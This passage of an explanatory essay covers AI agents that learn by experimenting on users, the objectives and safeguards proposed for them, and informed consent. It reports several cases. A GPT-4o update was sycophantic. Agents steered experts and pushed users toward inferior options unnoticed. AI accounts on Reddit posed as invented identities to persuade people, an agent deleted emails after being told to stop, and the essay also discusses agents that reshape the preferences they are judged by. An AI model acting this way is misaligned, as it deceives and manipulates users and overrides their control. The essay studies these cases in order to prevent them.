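| Natural shifts | What the person's would have been without the agent | Do nothing | No credit for helping people improve their wants |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, with influence forbidden | Do nothing | Forbids welcome influence too |
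| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | Do nothing | Overlooks delayed harm |
| Privileged | One reward function that somebody judges correct | Depends on the judge | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| ParetoUD | Every reward function the person could come to have | Do nothing | Often permits nothing else |

The initial objective gives the agent no reason to change the standard it will be judged by, but it can also lead the agent to stop a person from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will draw him back if he starts to doubt the theories. MIT IDE reports Schrage's similar argument that an agent aligned with what someone wanted in the past can lock them into being that person.

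The same objective can push people away from their starting preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An agent that serves this ambition makes him a poet, and he then hates it. The agent keeps him a poet because the original Derek would have approved, even though his new preferences assign a reward of −10 to each step. Using the preferences he would have developed without the agent doesn't help, since he would still have wanted to be a poet.

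ParetoUD is the most cautious of the proposals that still allow influence. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing by every reward function the person could come to have:

expected reward of π under R_θ ≥ expected reward of doing nothing under R_θ, for every θ

Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that no other passing policy can beat for one θ without doing worse for another. This rule allows influence that all the person's possible selves would welcome. For Bob, it leaves only doing nothing, because his original self objects to even one conspiracy theory. For the sleep assistant, one reachable state of mind in which the user would resent the lock could be enough to rule the lock out.

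A second example shows why none of these objectives can be right everywhere. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once she has exercised, she is glad of them and wants more. Carroll and colleagues gave this example the same numbers as Bob's. Most people would probably say the system should leave Bob alone, but many would say the trainer should nudge Diana. Because the numbers are the same, a rule that uses only them can't give both answers.

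A better description of Bob and Diana would probably include the missing difference, for instance that Bob came to his new views through falsehoods, but somebody would have to decide which differences matter and measure them. The model also assumes that the agent knows all the reward functions and how its actions change them. A real assistant would have to learn this partly by experimenting on the user.

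### Influence that people do not notice

If people could tell when an agent was influencing them, they could report it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 practitioners of causal inference. Each spent about an hour using the coding agent Claude Code to analyse data on an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

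The analysis included four decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, but to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its position. Because the agent's position was assigned at random, the participants' own views cannot explain why their choices matched it.

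Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the agent disagreed with a side they had already taken, they switched in 60% of cases, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). When justifying their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that six participants guessed the study was about AI influence, but none suspected that the agent's preferences were random.

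The evidence about the final recommendation is weaker. A separate coin toss for the recommendation shifted it by an estimated 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

The study provides little evidence about lasting preferences, because it covered one hour and one task in a field that was new to the participants, and the agent had instructions to take sides. The agent also spoke first in 77% of decisions, so many participants may have had no opinion for it to change. This is still a concern for an assistant that tries to learn preferences by asking, because people often have no settled view on its questions and may answer with the assistant's own guess if it mentions that first.

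Following the agent also had benefits. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 6% of the analyses with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those without it. Experience did not reliably protect participants from the agent's influence. Experts did more often break up the task and scrutinize the agent's work in Iqbal's *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a study of 20 professionals with varying expertise in data science, but that task had invalid solutions for them to catch. In the Anthropic study both options were defensible, so checking for mistakes would not have revealed the influence.

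Other evidence concerns agents that work against the user. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options in hypothetical financial or emotional decisions before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers secretly earned 100 points if the user came to prefer a particular inferior option, 50 for another inferior option and none for the best. These advisers shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Adding explicit manipulation tactics did not reliably increase the shift. In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of participants called the two kinds of misaligned adviser helpful, compared with 98% for a neutral one. Some participants suspected ulterior motives, but a satisfaction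 survey would have revealed little of the problem.

### When users reward the wrong behaviour

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

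OpenAI had also run an A/B test, an experiment that gives some users the new version and compares them with the rest. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Automated evaluations also generally looked good, though none specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

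A thumbs-up records how someone feels just after reading a reply. Carroll and colleagues point out that training on such ratings resembles their final objective, because the user judges the reply after it has had its effect. A model can earn a good rating by improving the answer or by putting the reader in a mood to approve of it. The episode shows that an experiment can accurately measure what users like and still favour something that harms them. Adding participants would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer without correcting it. The episode does not show that ChatGPT changed anyone's lasting preferences.

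### Keeping close to a known baseline

Several methods aim to limit harm while an agent explores. Conservative bandit algorithms apply to repeated choices, like the slot-machine problems described earlier, in which one option is a baseline with a known average reward μ₀. The designer picks a tolerance α, and the agent must keep its total reward after every round t above a floor:

total reward after t rounds ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

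Before trying an uncertain option, the agent checks whether the total would stay above the floor even if that option were as bad as the data allow. If not, it takes the baseline. The total then has a high probability of never dropping below the floor, but the agent learns more slowly.

Suppose the user rates ordinary evenings 6 out of 10 on average and α is 10%, so the floor is 5.4 points per night. The first locked night could score 0, so the assistant must wait until nine ordinary nights have passed. Those nights total 9 × 6 = 54 points, which is exactly the floor for ten nights. Once the assistant is confident that locked nights average at least 4, it can use locked nights three times in ten.

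The floor applies to the total, so one terrible night is acceptable if enough good ones came before it. The method also relies on people's ratings, which is a worse problem when the agent can change how they rate. With the same tolerance, a system that knew Bob's rewards would have to do nothing for 109 steps before showing him the first conspiracy theory. It would then have 1,090 points, and the −100 from that theory would leave it with 990, exactly the floor for 110 steps. After that, Bob would give it 100 points per step, so the floor would only delay his conversion.

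### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that needs no definition of harm. It keeps a set of models of the world that are plausible given its experience, and chooses the policy π with the best worst case:

maximize over π [ minimum over plausible models ν of the expected reward of π under ν ]

A more pessimistic agent keeps more models in the set. It would hardly ever try anything new, so it can hand decisions to a mentor, such as a human, and learn from what happens.

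Under three of the sleep assistant's six possible causal orders, a lock would be a burden without improving mood, so a pessimistic assistant would not lock itself. A sleep therapist acting as mentor might require a lock on certain nights. If the results from those nights ruled out these three orders, the assistant could start locking itself.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing any unprecedented event that is simple enough to describe, with a probability as high as the designer likes. This includes bad events that nobody thought to list. The agent also eventually does at least as well as its mentor. These guarantees are unusually strong, but there is a practical algorithm only for very simple sets of models.

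The guarantee also protects only against unprecedented events. If a user has often stayed up until three, it doesn't protect them from doing so again. Gradual changes in what someone wants have precedents too, since people's wants change all the time. The mentor must also be independent of the agent. If the therapist discusses each decision with the assistant first, and follows its advice as often as Anthropic's analysts followed Claude's, the assistant is partly deferring to itself.

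### Penalties and blocked paths

A side-effect penalty subtracts points for changing the world more than necessary:

score = reward − λ × distance between the actual state and the state if the agent had done nothing

The designer chooses the weight λ and a measure of distance. One measure is how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. This gives irreversible actions a large penalty without anyone having to list them. Comparing with inaction is better than comparing with the starting state, because an agent that tries to preserve the starting state may prevent changes that would have happened anyway.

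Suppose the system loses λ points for every step at which Bob becomes or stays a conspiracy theorist. Before the penalty, influencing him gains it 90H − 200 points over H steps. A λ of 24 is enough to prevent the influence over three steps, but λ must be 90 to prevent it however long the system runs. Diana's numbers are the same, so a λ of 90 would also stop the trainer from ever getting her off the couch.

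Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, take a different approach. They don't try to keep the person constant. They remove the agent's reason to change them. Their method applies to "delicate" parts of the state, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as someone's political beliefs. The agent scores an action a as if the delicate part Z had developed as it would have under a default action ā:

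score of a = expected utility if the agent takes a but Z develops as under ā

Suppose a nightly message would raise the user's rating of their evenings by 2 points, 0.5 because they sleep more and 1.5 because being tired starts to bother them less. If how much tiredness bothers them is treated as delicate, only the 0.5 counts. The assistant would therefore choose a different message that adds 1 point through sleep alone, even though the user would rate the first one higher. In Bob's case, all three conspiracy theories count as −100, so the system has no incentive to show them.

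Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to control Z, but the agent can still change Z by accident. The method is therefore safe only if Z is what they call stable, meaning that accidental changes to it are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable Z to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a hammer. Nobody has a general way to prove that a person is stable in this sense, and lonely or unwell people may be less stable.

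Computing the score also requires knowing how much of an action's effect passes through Z. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can identify this only for effects within a single time step. The assistant could measure the 2-point rise with a trial, but dividing it into 0.5 and 1.5 would require assumptions about how the user's mind works. An agent that is experimenting because it lacks a causal model of the user has little basis for those assumptions.

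### When nobody knows what harm would look like

Each of these methods depends on an input that the agent may have wrong. The conservative floor needs ratings that reflect the user's interests, the penalty needs a distance measure that captures what matters, and the path-specific score needs a list of delicate variables. If the assistant doesn't know that late-night conversations are its user's only company, it may not count losing them as a harm under any of these methods.

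Cohen and Hutter's agent is a partial exception, because it uses a record of what has already happened instead of a model of harm. ParetoUD similarly compares everything with doing nothing. Such comparisons require less knowledge, but somebody has to decide what "doing nothing" means. For an assistant that already talks to its user every night, it could mean continuing to talk, which might be what keeps the user awake, or falling silent, which might be the larger change.

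Taking small steps that can be undone is a common answer to harm an agent can't foresee. It works well for an experiment like the locked night, since one night does little damage and the assistant can unlock itself the next day. But smaller effects take more people to detect. By the earlier calculation, reducing an effect from 0.2 to 0.05 standard deviations raises the number needed per group from 392 to 6,279, so the total change imposed on the treated group rises from about 78 to 314 standard deviations. Smaller steps therefore reduce total harm only if harm grows faster than the square of the step's size. That is plausible for sleep loss, where one sleepless night is probably much worse than several slightly short ones, but less so for persuasion.

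Small changes can also add up. If the assistant makes late conversations slightly more important to the user every week, the user may approve of each change by that week's standards and end up with a life they would have rejected at the start. To catch this, the assistant could record the user's answers before the experiment and compare later answers with those, not just with last week's. If the difference is large, the assistant should pause and ask the user about it. Automatically reversing the change would lock the user into their old preferences.

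Reversing an action also may not reverse its effects. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o within days, and the full rollback took about 24 hours, but this could not undo what people had decided or come to believe after talking to the sycophantic version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days' exposure could affect many people. An agent can test whether an effect is reversible by stopping the treatment and checking whether people's answers return to what they were before. It should test this on a few people before involving many, because the effect may be permanent for the first participants.

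A reviewer who hasn't talked to the agent can compare the user's answers from before and after the experiment, and may notice a change that both the agent and the user missed. Reviewers who see data from many users can also find harms that are rare in any one person's history. Tech Digest reports an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations in which about one in 1,300 showed signs that the AI had distorted the user's view of reality. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, Anthropic later let three outside groups study aggregate findings from about 250,000 conversations each. At the earlier rate, each sample would contain about 190 such cases, probably enough to reveal a pattern that an individual user could not see.

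Review fails if the reviewers share the agent's biases or lack the power to stop it. KIberblick reports that in the Anthropic study, an agent without assigned leanings chose the same options in 91% of runs, so several reviewers who rely on the same model may agree only because the model tends to make the same choices. OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem, but the company gave more weight to the A/B test. It has since promised to let qualitative warnings block a launch even when the metrics look good.

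An easier safeguard is for the agent to ask for the person's opinion before giving its own, or to present the best argument for each option, as Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest. Before the first locked night, the sleep assistant could ask its user to write down how much the late conversations matter and which changes in themselves they would welcome. Some users may want to stop caring about the conversations. Carroll and colleagues' reward functions cannot directly express that wish, because they score events and not changes in the person.

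## Consent as a limit on what may be tried

Before the first locked night, the sleep assistant's user also has to decide whether to allow the experiment. Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part after being told what will happen, and they can withdraw it later. An agent can treat a lack of consent as a drawback that a large enough benefit outweighs, or it can treat consent as a limit and remove the intervention from the admissible set, however large the benefit.

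Eslami (2026), in *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification*, describes a model that contains both a set of admissible interventions and a cost c(q) for each intervention q. The quantity d_q measures how much the true causal model and a false one disagree about the results of q. If the agent gives costs a weight of λ, it can tell the two models apart only if some admissible q satisfies

d_q > λ × c(q)

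Small disagreements between models therefore go undetected when the cost is high, but a large disagreement can still justify the experiment. A refusal rules out q altogether, so a disagreement of any size can go undetected if no other intervention reveals it.

### A cost or a boundary

The best argument for weighing consent against the benefits of a trial, instead of treating it as an absolute limit, is that not experimenting also harms people. Suppose a company is about to lock its assistant every night for a million users. A trial that locked it for about 400 of them could detect an average harm of 0.2 standard deviations. Without a trial, the company locks it for all million and may never find out that this made them worse off, because it has no comparison group.

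Many people nevertheless object more to the trial. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) report 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Some participants judged a decision to give everyone policy A, others judged a decision to give everyone policy B, and others judged a randomized test of the two. People often approved of either untested policy but disapproved of the test, even when they had no reason to prefer A or B.

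Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn replied that this pattern can arise without any dislike of experiments. Suppose half of people rate A at 5 and B at 2, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy averages 3.5. If everyone rates the test as low as the policy they like less, the test averages 2, although nobody minds the randomization. Heck and colleagues (2020) therefore asked the same people about both policies and the test, in five further studies with 1,955 participants. Many still disapproved of the test while approving of both policies, so the flaw in the original comparison is real but does not explain the whole effect.

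These objections look inconsistent, and a company that gave in to them would learn less and probably do more harm. But the argument about untested policies shows only that if a company may impose either A or B on everyone, it may usually also choose between them at random. It doesn't show that the company may impose them. Users generally accept that a developer decides where a button goes, so a test of two positions needs no separate permission. If a user has refused a nightly lock, the company should not impose it on them, with or without a test.

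The case for a boundary is strongest when the experimenter is an AI agent. The agent estimates the benefit using a causal model and a reward function that it is still learning. If it overestimates the benefit, it will override a refusal for no good reason, and the user's objection may have been the best evidence of the mistake. A boundary protects the user even when the estimate is wrong. This protection matters more as an assistant gains users, because overriding any one of them becomes easier to justify.

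Users should be able to agree in advance to a class of minor changes, with the assistant asking separately about anything outside it. Requiring consent for each variation would be absurd, since the assistant would have to ask before trying even a shorter greeting.

### What a refusal does to learning

Suppose the assistant wants to know whether late use (U) shortens sleep (S). It could lock itself on random nights, at a cost of 1, but the user refuses any change to U. If the user agrees to changes in S, the assistant can still set S at random, at a cost of 8, and observe U.

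| Response of late use when the assistant sets sleep | Without hidden common causes | With possible hidden common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Late use does not affect sleep | Late use does not affect sleep |
| Does not change | Late use affects sleep | Unknown |

If changing sleep changes late use, then sleep affects late use, and an arrow from late use back to sleep would create a loop. If late use doesn't change, the link in the log could exist because late use shortens sleep or because night shifts affect both. Only an intervention on late use would directly distinguish these two explanations. The refusal therefore means that the answer takes eight times the resources to get, and sometimes makes it impossible to get.

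It can also make the whole investigation pointless. In the earlier example, the best plan started by locking the assistant and had an expected net benefit of 4 percentage points of low-mood days. Suppose the user now rules out the lock both as an experiment and as a permanent change, so the only remaining decision is whether to adopt the sleep programme. An experiment on sleep has a one in three chance of showing that sleep comes first, which makes the programme worth 11 points after its burden. It has a one in six chance of showing the order U, S, M, which makes the programme worth 15 − 10 = 5. In all other cases the user should change nothing. The value of the experiment is

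1/3 × 11 + 1/6 × 5 = 4.5

This is less than its cost of 8, so the assistant should run no experiment. By the assistant's estimate, the user loses 4 points by refusing. An assistant that subtracted 3 points for overriding a refusal would go ahead anyway, and one that subtracted 5 would not, so the user's protection would depend on a number someone else chose. The estimate also leaves out the user's reason for refusing. The assistant can ask why, and may learn of a milder version the user would accept, such as a lock with a button to open it.

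### Volunteers and invitations

With many users, an agent can respect refusals and still run a randomized trial, for example by asking who is willing and randomizing only among the volunteers. If the lock improves volunteers' mood by 0.5 standard deviations, the usual power calculation gives 63 people per group. If 30% of users volunteer, the company has to ask 420 people to find 126 volunteers.

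The result may not hold for people who didn't volunteer. Those who volunteer for a lock probably include many who already want to stop talking at night, and those who decline may include users whose only company is the assistant. A trial of volunteers could therefore show a large benefit from a lock that would harm most of the people who declined it.

The alternative is to randomize invitations. The company offers the lock to a random half of users and lets each of them accept or decline. It then compares everyone who got an offer, including those who declined, with everyone who didn't. If 30% accept and the lock improves their mood by 0.5 standard deviations, the average difference between the groups is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 standard deviations. The number of people a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so this trial needs 1/0.3² ≈ 11 times as many people as it would if everyone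 accepted.

| | Randomize volunteers | Randomize invitations |
|---|---|---|
| Effect to detect | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| People per group | 63 | 698 |
| People who actually get the lock | 63 | 209 |
| Question answered | What the lock does to volunteers | What offering the lock does to users in general |

The second question is the right one for a company that plans to offer the lock rather than impose it. Dividing 0.15 by 0.3 also gives the average effect on those who accepted, provided the offer itself doesn't affect anyone's mood and nobody gets the lock without an offer. Neither design shows what the lock would do to people who refuse it. Showing that directly would require imposing the lock on them after they had refused it.

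The invitation design also has an ethical weakness, because the company needs mood data from people who got no offer and may not know they are in a study. The company should ask everyone for permission to use their data before randomizing the offers.

A company with millions of users may be able to include 11 times as many people, but an assistant with one user would need 11 times as many nights. If it offers the lock on random nights and the user accepts 30% of the time, the earlier five-month experiment would take nearly five years.

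### The University of Zurich experiment

Researchers who think that consent would spoil a study sometimes leave it out. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich used AI to argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum of nearly four million people, without telling them that some of the comments came from AI systems. Members of the forum post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view.

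According to the team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the system randomly assigned each suitable new post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models saw only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas imitated the forum's style. For each post, the system generated 16 replies, ranked them in a knockout tournament judged by a language model, and posted the winner after a random delay. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

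The system commented on 1,061 posts. The team left out posts that somebody later deleted, which reduced the sample to 478.

| Source of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, forum style | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The large gap between AI and human commenters may partly reflect which posts each answered, because the team randomized posts among the three AI conditions but not between AI and humans. Profiling the post authors, the most intrusive part of the design, made no detectable difference.

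The comments themselves were often deceptive. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) list accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released, and found that 43% claimed a personal or professional identity. The moderators gave a higher total of about 1,700 comments, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025).

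The team also deceived its own AI system about consent. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the team wrote in its profiling prompt that the users had given informed consent, so the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. An agent that accepts such a statement without checking can take part in an experiment its subjects never agreed to.

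According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the team applied for ethics review in April 2024 with a project of four studies, one of which involved chatbots in online forums. The ethics committee called that study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The team's abstract describes the study as approved. The moderators say that the team later switched from arguments based on values to personalized ones without consulting the committee again.

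The team argued in its defence that people behave differently when they know someone may be trying to persuade them. Ho quotes the team's view that studies with consent can't show how users would respond to real bad actors. The team also pointed to its manual checks and the importance of the topic. The university initially told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, who called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

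The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and told the forum in late April. They said they would have refused permission. The university formally warned the principal investigator and promised stricter review, including coordination with online communities. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The team apologized, decided not to publish and stopped using the data, so the study would contribute little to public knowledge even though the forum's members had already been subjected to it.

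In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), bioethicist Samia Hurst set out four conditions for research without consent. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be worth it. Researchers should also tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Research in a community should also have permission from whoever is responsible for that community. She thinks the Zurich study's invented trauma therapist probably took it out of the low-risk category, but admits that she might not have foreseen this as a reviewer.

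Another method would probably have worked. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla later studied covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), with 3,160 people they had openly recruited to use a chatbot. After four weeks of use, the researchers told some copies of the chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

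Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The subject came up for only 60% of the covert group, which diluted the effect as declined invitations do. If the instruction affected only those people, it moved them by about 0.034/0.6 = 0.057 standard deviations. The setting was partly artificial because the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. Signing up for a chatbot is also not by itself consent to hidden persuasion. But the study shows that researchers can measure such persuasion over weeks of use among people who chose to talk to an AI system, without entering a forum whose members came to talk to other people.

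### What research rules require

Most modern research ethics builds on the Belmont Report, a 1979 US document that sets out three principles. Respect for persons requires researchers to let people decide whether to take part, and to protect those less able to decide. Beneficence requires them to avoid harm and weigh benefits against risks. Justice requires them to distribute the burdens and benefits of research fairly. The report contains both views of consent, because respect for persons limits the trade-offs that beneficence allows.

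The Common Rule turns these principles into regulations for research that US federal agencies conduct or fund. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (Krafft, Macy and Pentland, 2016) summarizes its conditions for waiving consent as very low risk and difficulty in obtaining consent. More exactly, a review board must find that the research involves no more than minimal risk, that it could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and that the waiver will not harm participants' rights and welfare. Expecting people to refuse does not by itself make it impracticable to ask them. If the study uses identifiable information, the board must also find that the researchers could not practicably do without it. Where appropriate, researchers must explain the study to participants afterwards.

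*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) is closer to the kind of study that a waiver suits. Its researchers used human and bot accounts to give awards to Reddit users without asking them first. The accounts' profiles said that they existed to give awards. The researchers planned to explain the experiment in a public post because they expected recipients would hardly remember what a private message was about. An unexpected award burdens people much less than an argument with an invented rape victim, but many recipients won't see a public post.

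The Common Rule generally doesn't cover a company that experiments on its users with its own money, unless the product falls under other rules, such as those for medical devices. Facebook, for example, changed the emotional content of nearly 700,000 people's news feeds for a week in 2012. Cornell University, whose researchers helped analyse the results, decided that its review programme did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Krafft and colleagues note that the lack of informed consent became a major complaint when the study came out.

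An assistant may also fall outside the rule because the rule defines research as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) also uses this phrase to define human participants. An assistant that experiments only to learn how one user sleeps isn't seeking such knowledge, although the locked nights burden that user just as much.

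Even where the norms are clear, AI researchers often don't report following them. McKee used a language model to check papers from two leading AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. About 9% had collected new data from people, and only 17.5% of those mentioned consent. Some of the others may have obtained consent without reporting it.

### Testing rules in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies as well as universities, but its testing rules cover only high-risk systems. Article 60 governs real-world tests outside regulatory sandboxes, the testing programmes that public authorities supervise. As adopted in 2024, it covered a list of uses that includes hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending it to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. It also proposed an Article 60a, under which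 tests involving products with separate approval systems, such as cars and aircraft, would depend on voluntary agreements between the Commission and member states. Amendments along these lines became law in July 2026.

Under Article 60, a provider must submit a testing plan to the authorities, and in many countries the plan counts as approved if they don't respond within 30 days. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once for up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason, and they can ask for their personal data to be deleted.

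To obtain consent under Article 61, the provider must first explain the test's purpose, conditions, expected duration and possible inconvenience, as well as the right to refuse and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. It must document the consent and give participants a copy. The main exception is for law enforcement, where a test can go ahead without consent if asking for consent would make the test impossible. Such a test must not negatively affect the people involved, and the provider must delete their data afterwards.

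Articles 60 and 61 have applied since August 2026, but most duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. The Act exempts AI systems that exist solely for scientific research.

An ordinary sleep assistant is neither on the list nor a regulated product, so these articles would not apply to it, though data protection law would. The articles probably would apply if its developer sold it as a medical device. The five-month experiment would then fit within the first six months, but the version in which the lock has a smaller effect needs nearly two years and would not fit even with the extension. The rule on reversing decisions also suits a lock better than persuasion, because nobody can make a person forget an argument.

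### Consent to a plan that does not exist yet

Both the Common Rule and the AI Act assume that researchers know in advance what they will do. An adaptive agent chooses each experiment after seeing earlier results, so it can't describe the whole series beforehand. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues warned that some of the usual ways of reducing ethical risk are hard to apply to this kind of autonomous experimentation.

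Everything the sleep assistant might try can still be listed on one page. It will lock itself on random nights, and depending on the result, it may then ask to test bedtimes. But an agent that sets 20 variables one at a time could carry out its first five interventions in 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 different sequences, too many for anyone to consent to each separately.

The user can instead consent to a set of interventions and let the agent choose among them. The assistant might ask for permission to lock itself between eleven and six, on at most half the nights, for up to five months, with a button that unlocks it in an emergency. Anything else would need a new request.

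The limits need careful wording because the agent may go as far as they allow. A user who allows "any bedtime between nine and three" may expect something like eleven, but Xu and Zhang's method would try only nine and three. Agreeing to each intervention separately doesn't mean agreeing to every combination, so the user should also be able to limit the total burden.

Consent can also become outdated as results come in. If the first two months suggest that locked nights worsen the user's mood, the user consented without evidence that might change their decision. Telling the user every result might influence their later mood reports, so the assistant and user could agree in advance on which findings would pause the experiment. These should always include signs of serious harm.

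*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) lists conditions for valid consent beyond a visible "yes". The person must be free from coercion, mentally able to decide and paying attention, and must have true and complete beliefs about what they are agreeing to. The asker must not mislead them or hold power over them. An assistant that asks at midnight, when its user is tired and wants to keep talking, could fail several of these conditions. The assistant may also be good at persuading people to agree, so it would be safer for the developer to set the wording of the request beforehand than to let the assistant learn which wording gets the most agreement.

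### Permissions that people set and revoke

Permissions only help if people use them to restrict the agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three permission systems on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group decided whether to approve each action, another decided only on actions that an AI reviewer flagged, and a third wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

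| Permission system | Share of the seven extra actions blocked | Approval requests per person |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60% | 18.0 |
| AI reviewer flags actions | 54% | 10.0 |
| Standing rules | 40% | 10.9 |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the extra actions when the agent asked. This may be because having set rules made them feel protected, but the study didn't test this.

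The study's participants had nothing real at stake, and late in recruitment Yan added people only to the standing-rules group, so the comparison was not fully randomized. An extra action, such as buying cheap travel insurance, could also be welcome. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on a long series of approval requests during an experiment. A few firm "never" rules, chosen in advance, would protect the sleep assistant's user better than a nightly request that they soon approve from habit.

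Software also has to enforce the rules. Yan cites a researcher whose agent started deleting her emails despite being told to confirm before acting, and continued when she told it to stop. In a separate test, a language model sorted tools into categories so that rules could be applied to them. In simulations of "never" rules, its sorting let through 14% of the tools that should have been blocked. For a small experiment, a developer can avoid this uncertainty by listing the exact permitted actions and blocking everything else.

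Permissions should also expire unless the user renews them, and withdrawing should be as easy as agreeing. Letting people leave can bias the results, because those who leave are often those whom the experiment harms. In the earlier example of a lock that helps 70% of users and harms the rest, the true average effect is 0.2 standard deviations. If everyone it harms withdraws and the agent analyses only those who stay, it will find a benefit of 0.5. The agent should count withdrawals as an outcome, and ask people who leave whether it may keep the data already collected from them.

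### Other people who are affected

A user can't consent for the other people an experiment affects. If the assistant sends its user to bed at nine, the user's partner loses their evening together. If it locks itself at eleven, the user may phone a friend instead. Singh gives the example of an agent that posts a group photo for its user, Alice. Her consent doesn't cover the friends in the photo, and he argues that ideally anyone an action might harm should consent to it.

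Taken literally, this ideal would rule out many harmless experiments. If five people are affected and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is about 33% (0.8⁵). A more workable rule is to ask third parties when the experiment would impose more on them than the user's ordinary choices do. Under this rule, the partner should have a say in a month of nine o'clock bedtimes, but the friend doesn't need to approve a lock that might lead to one late call, which they can decline to answer.

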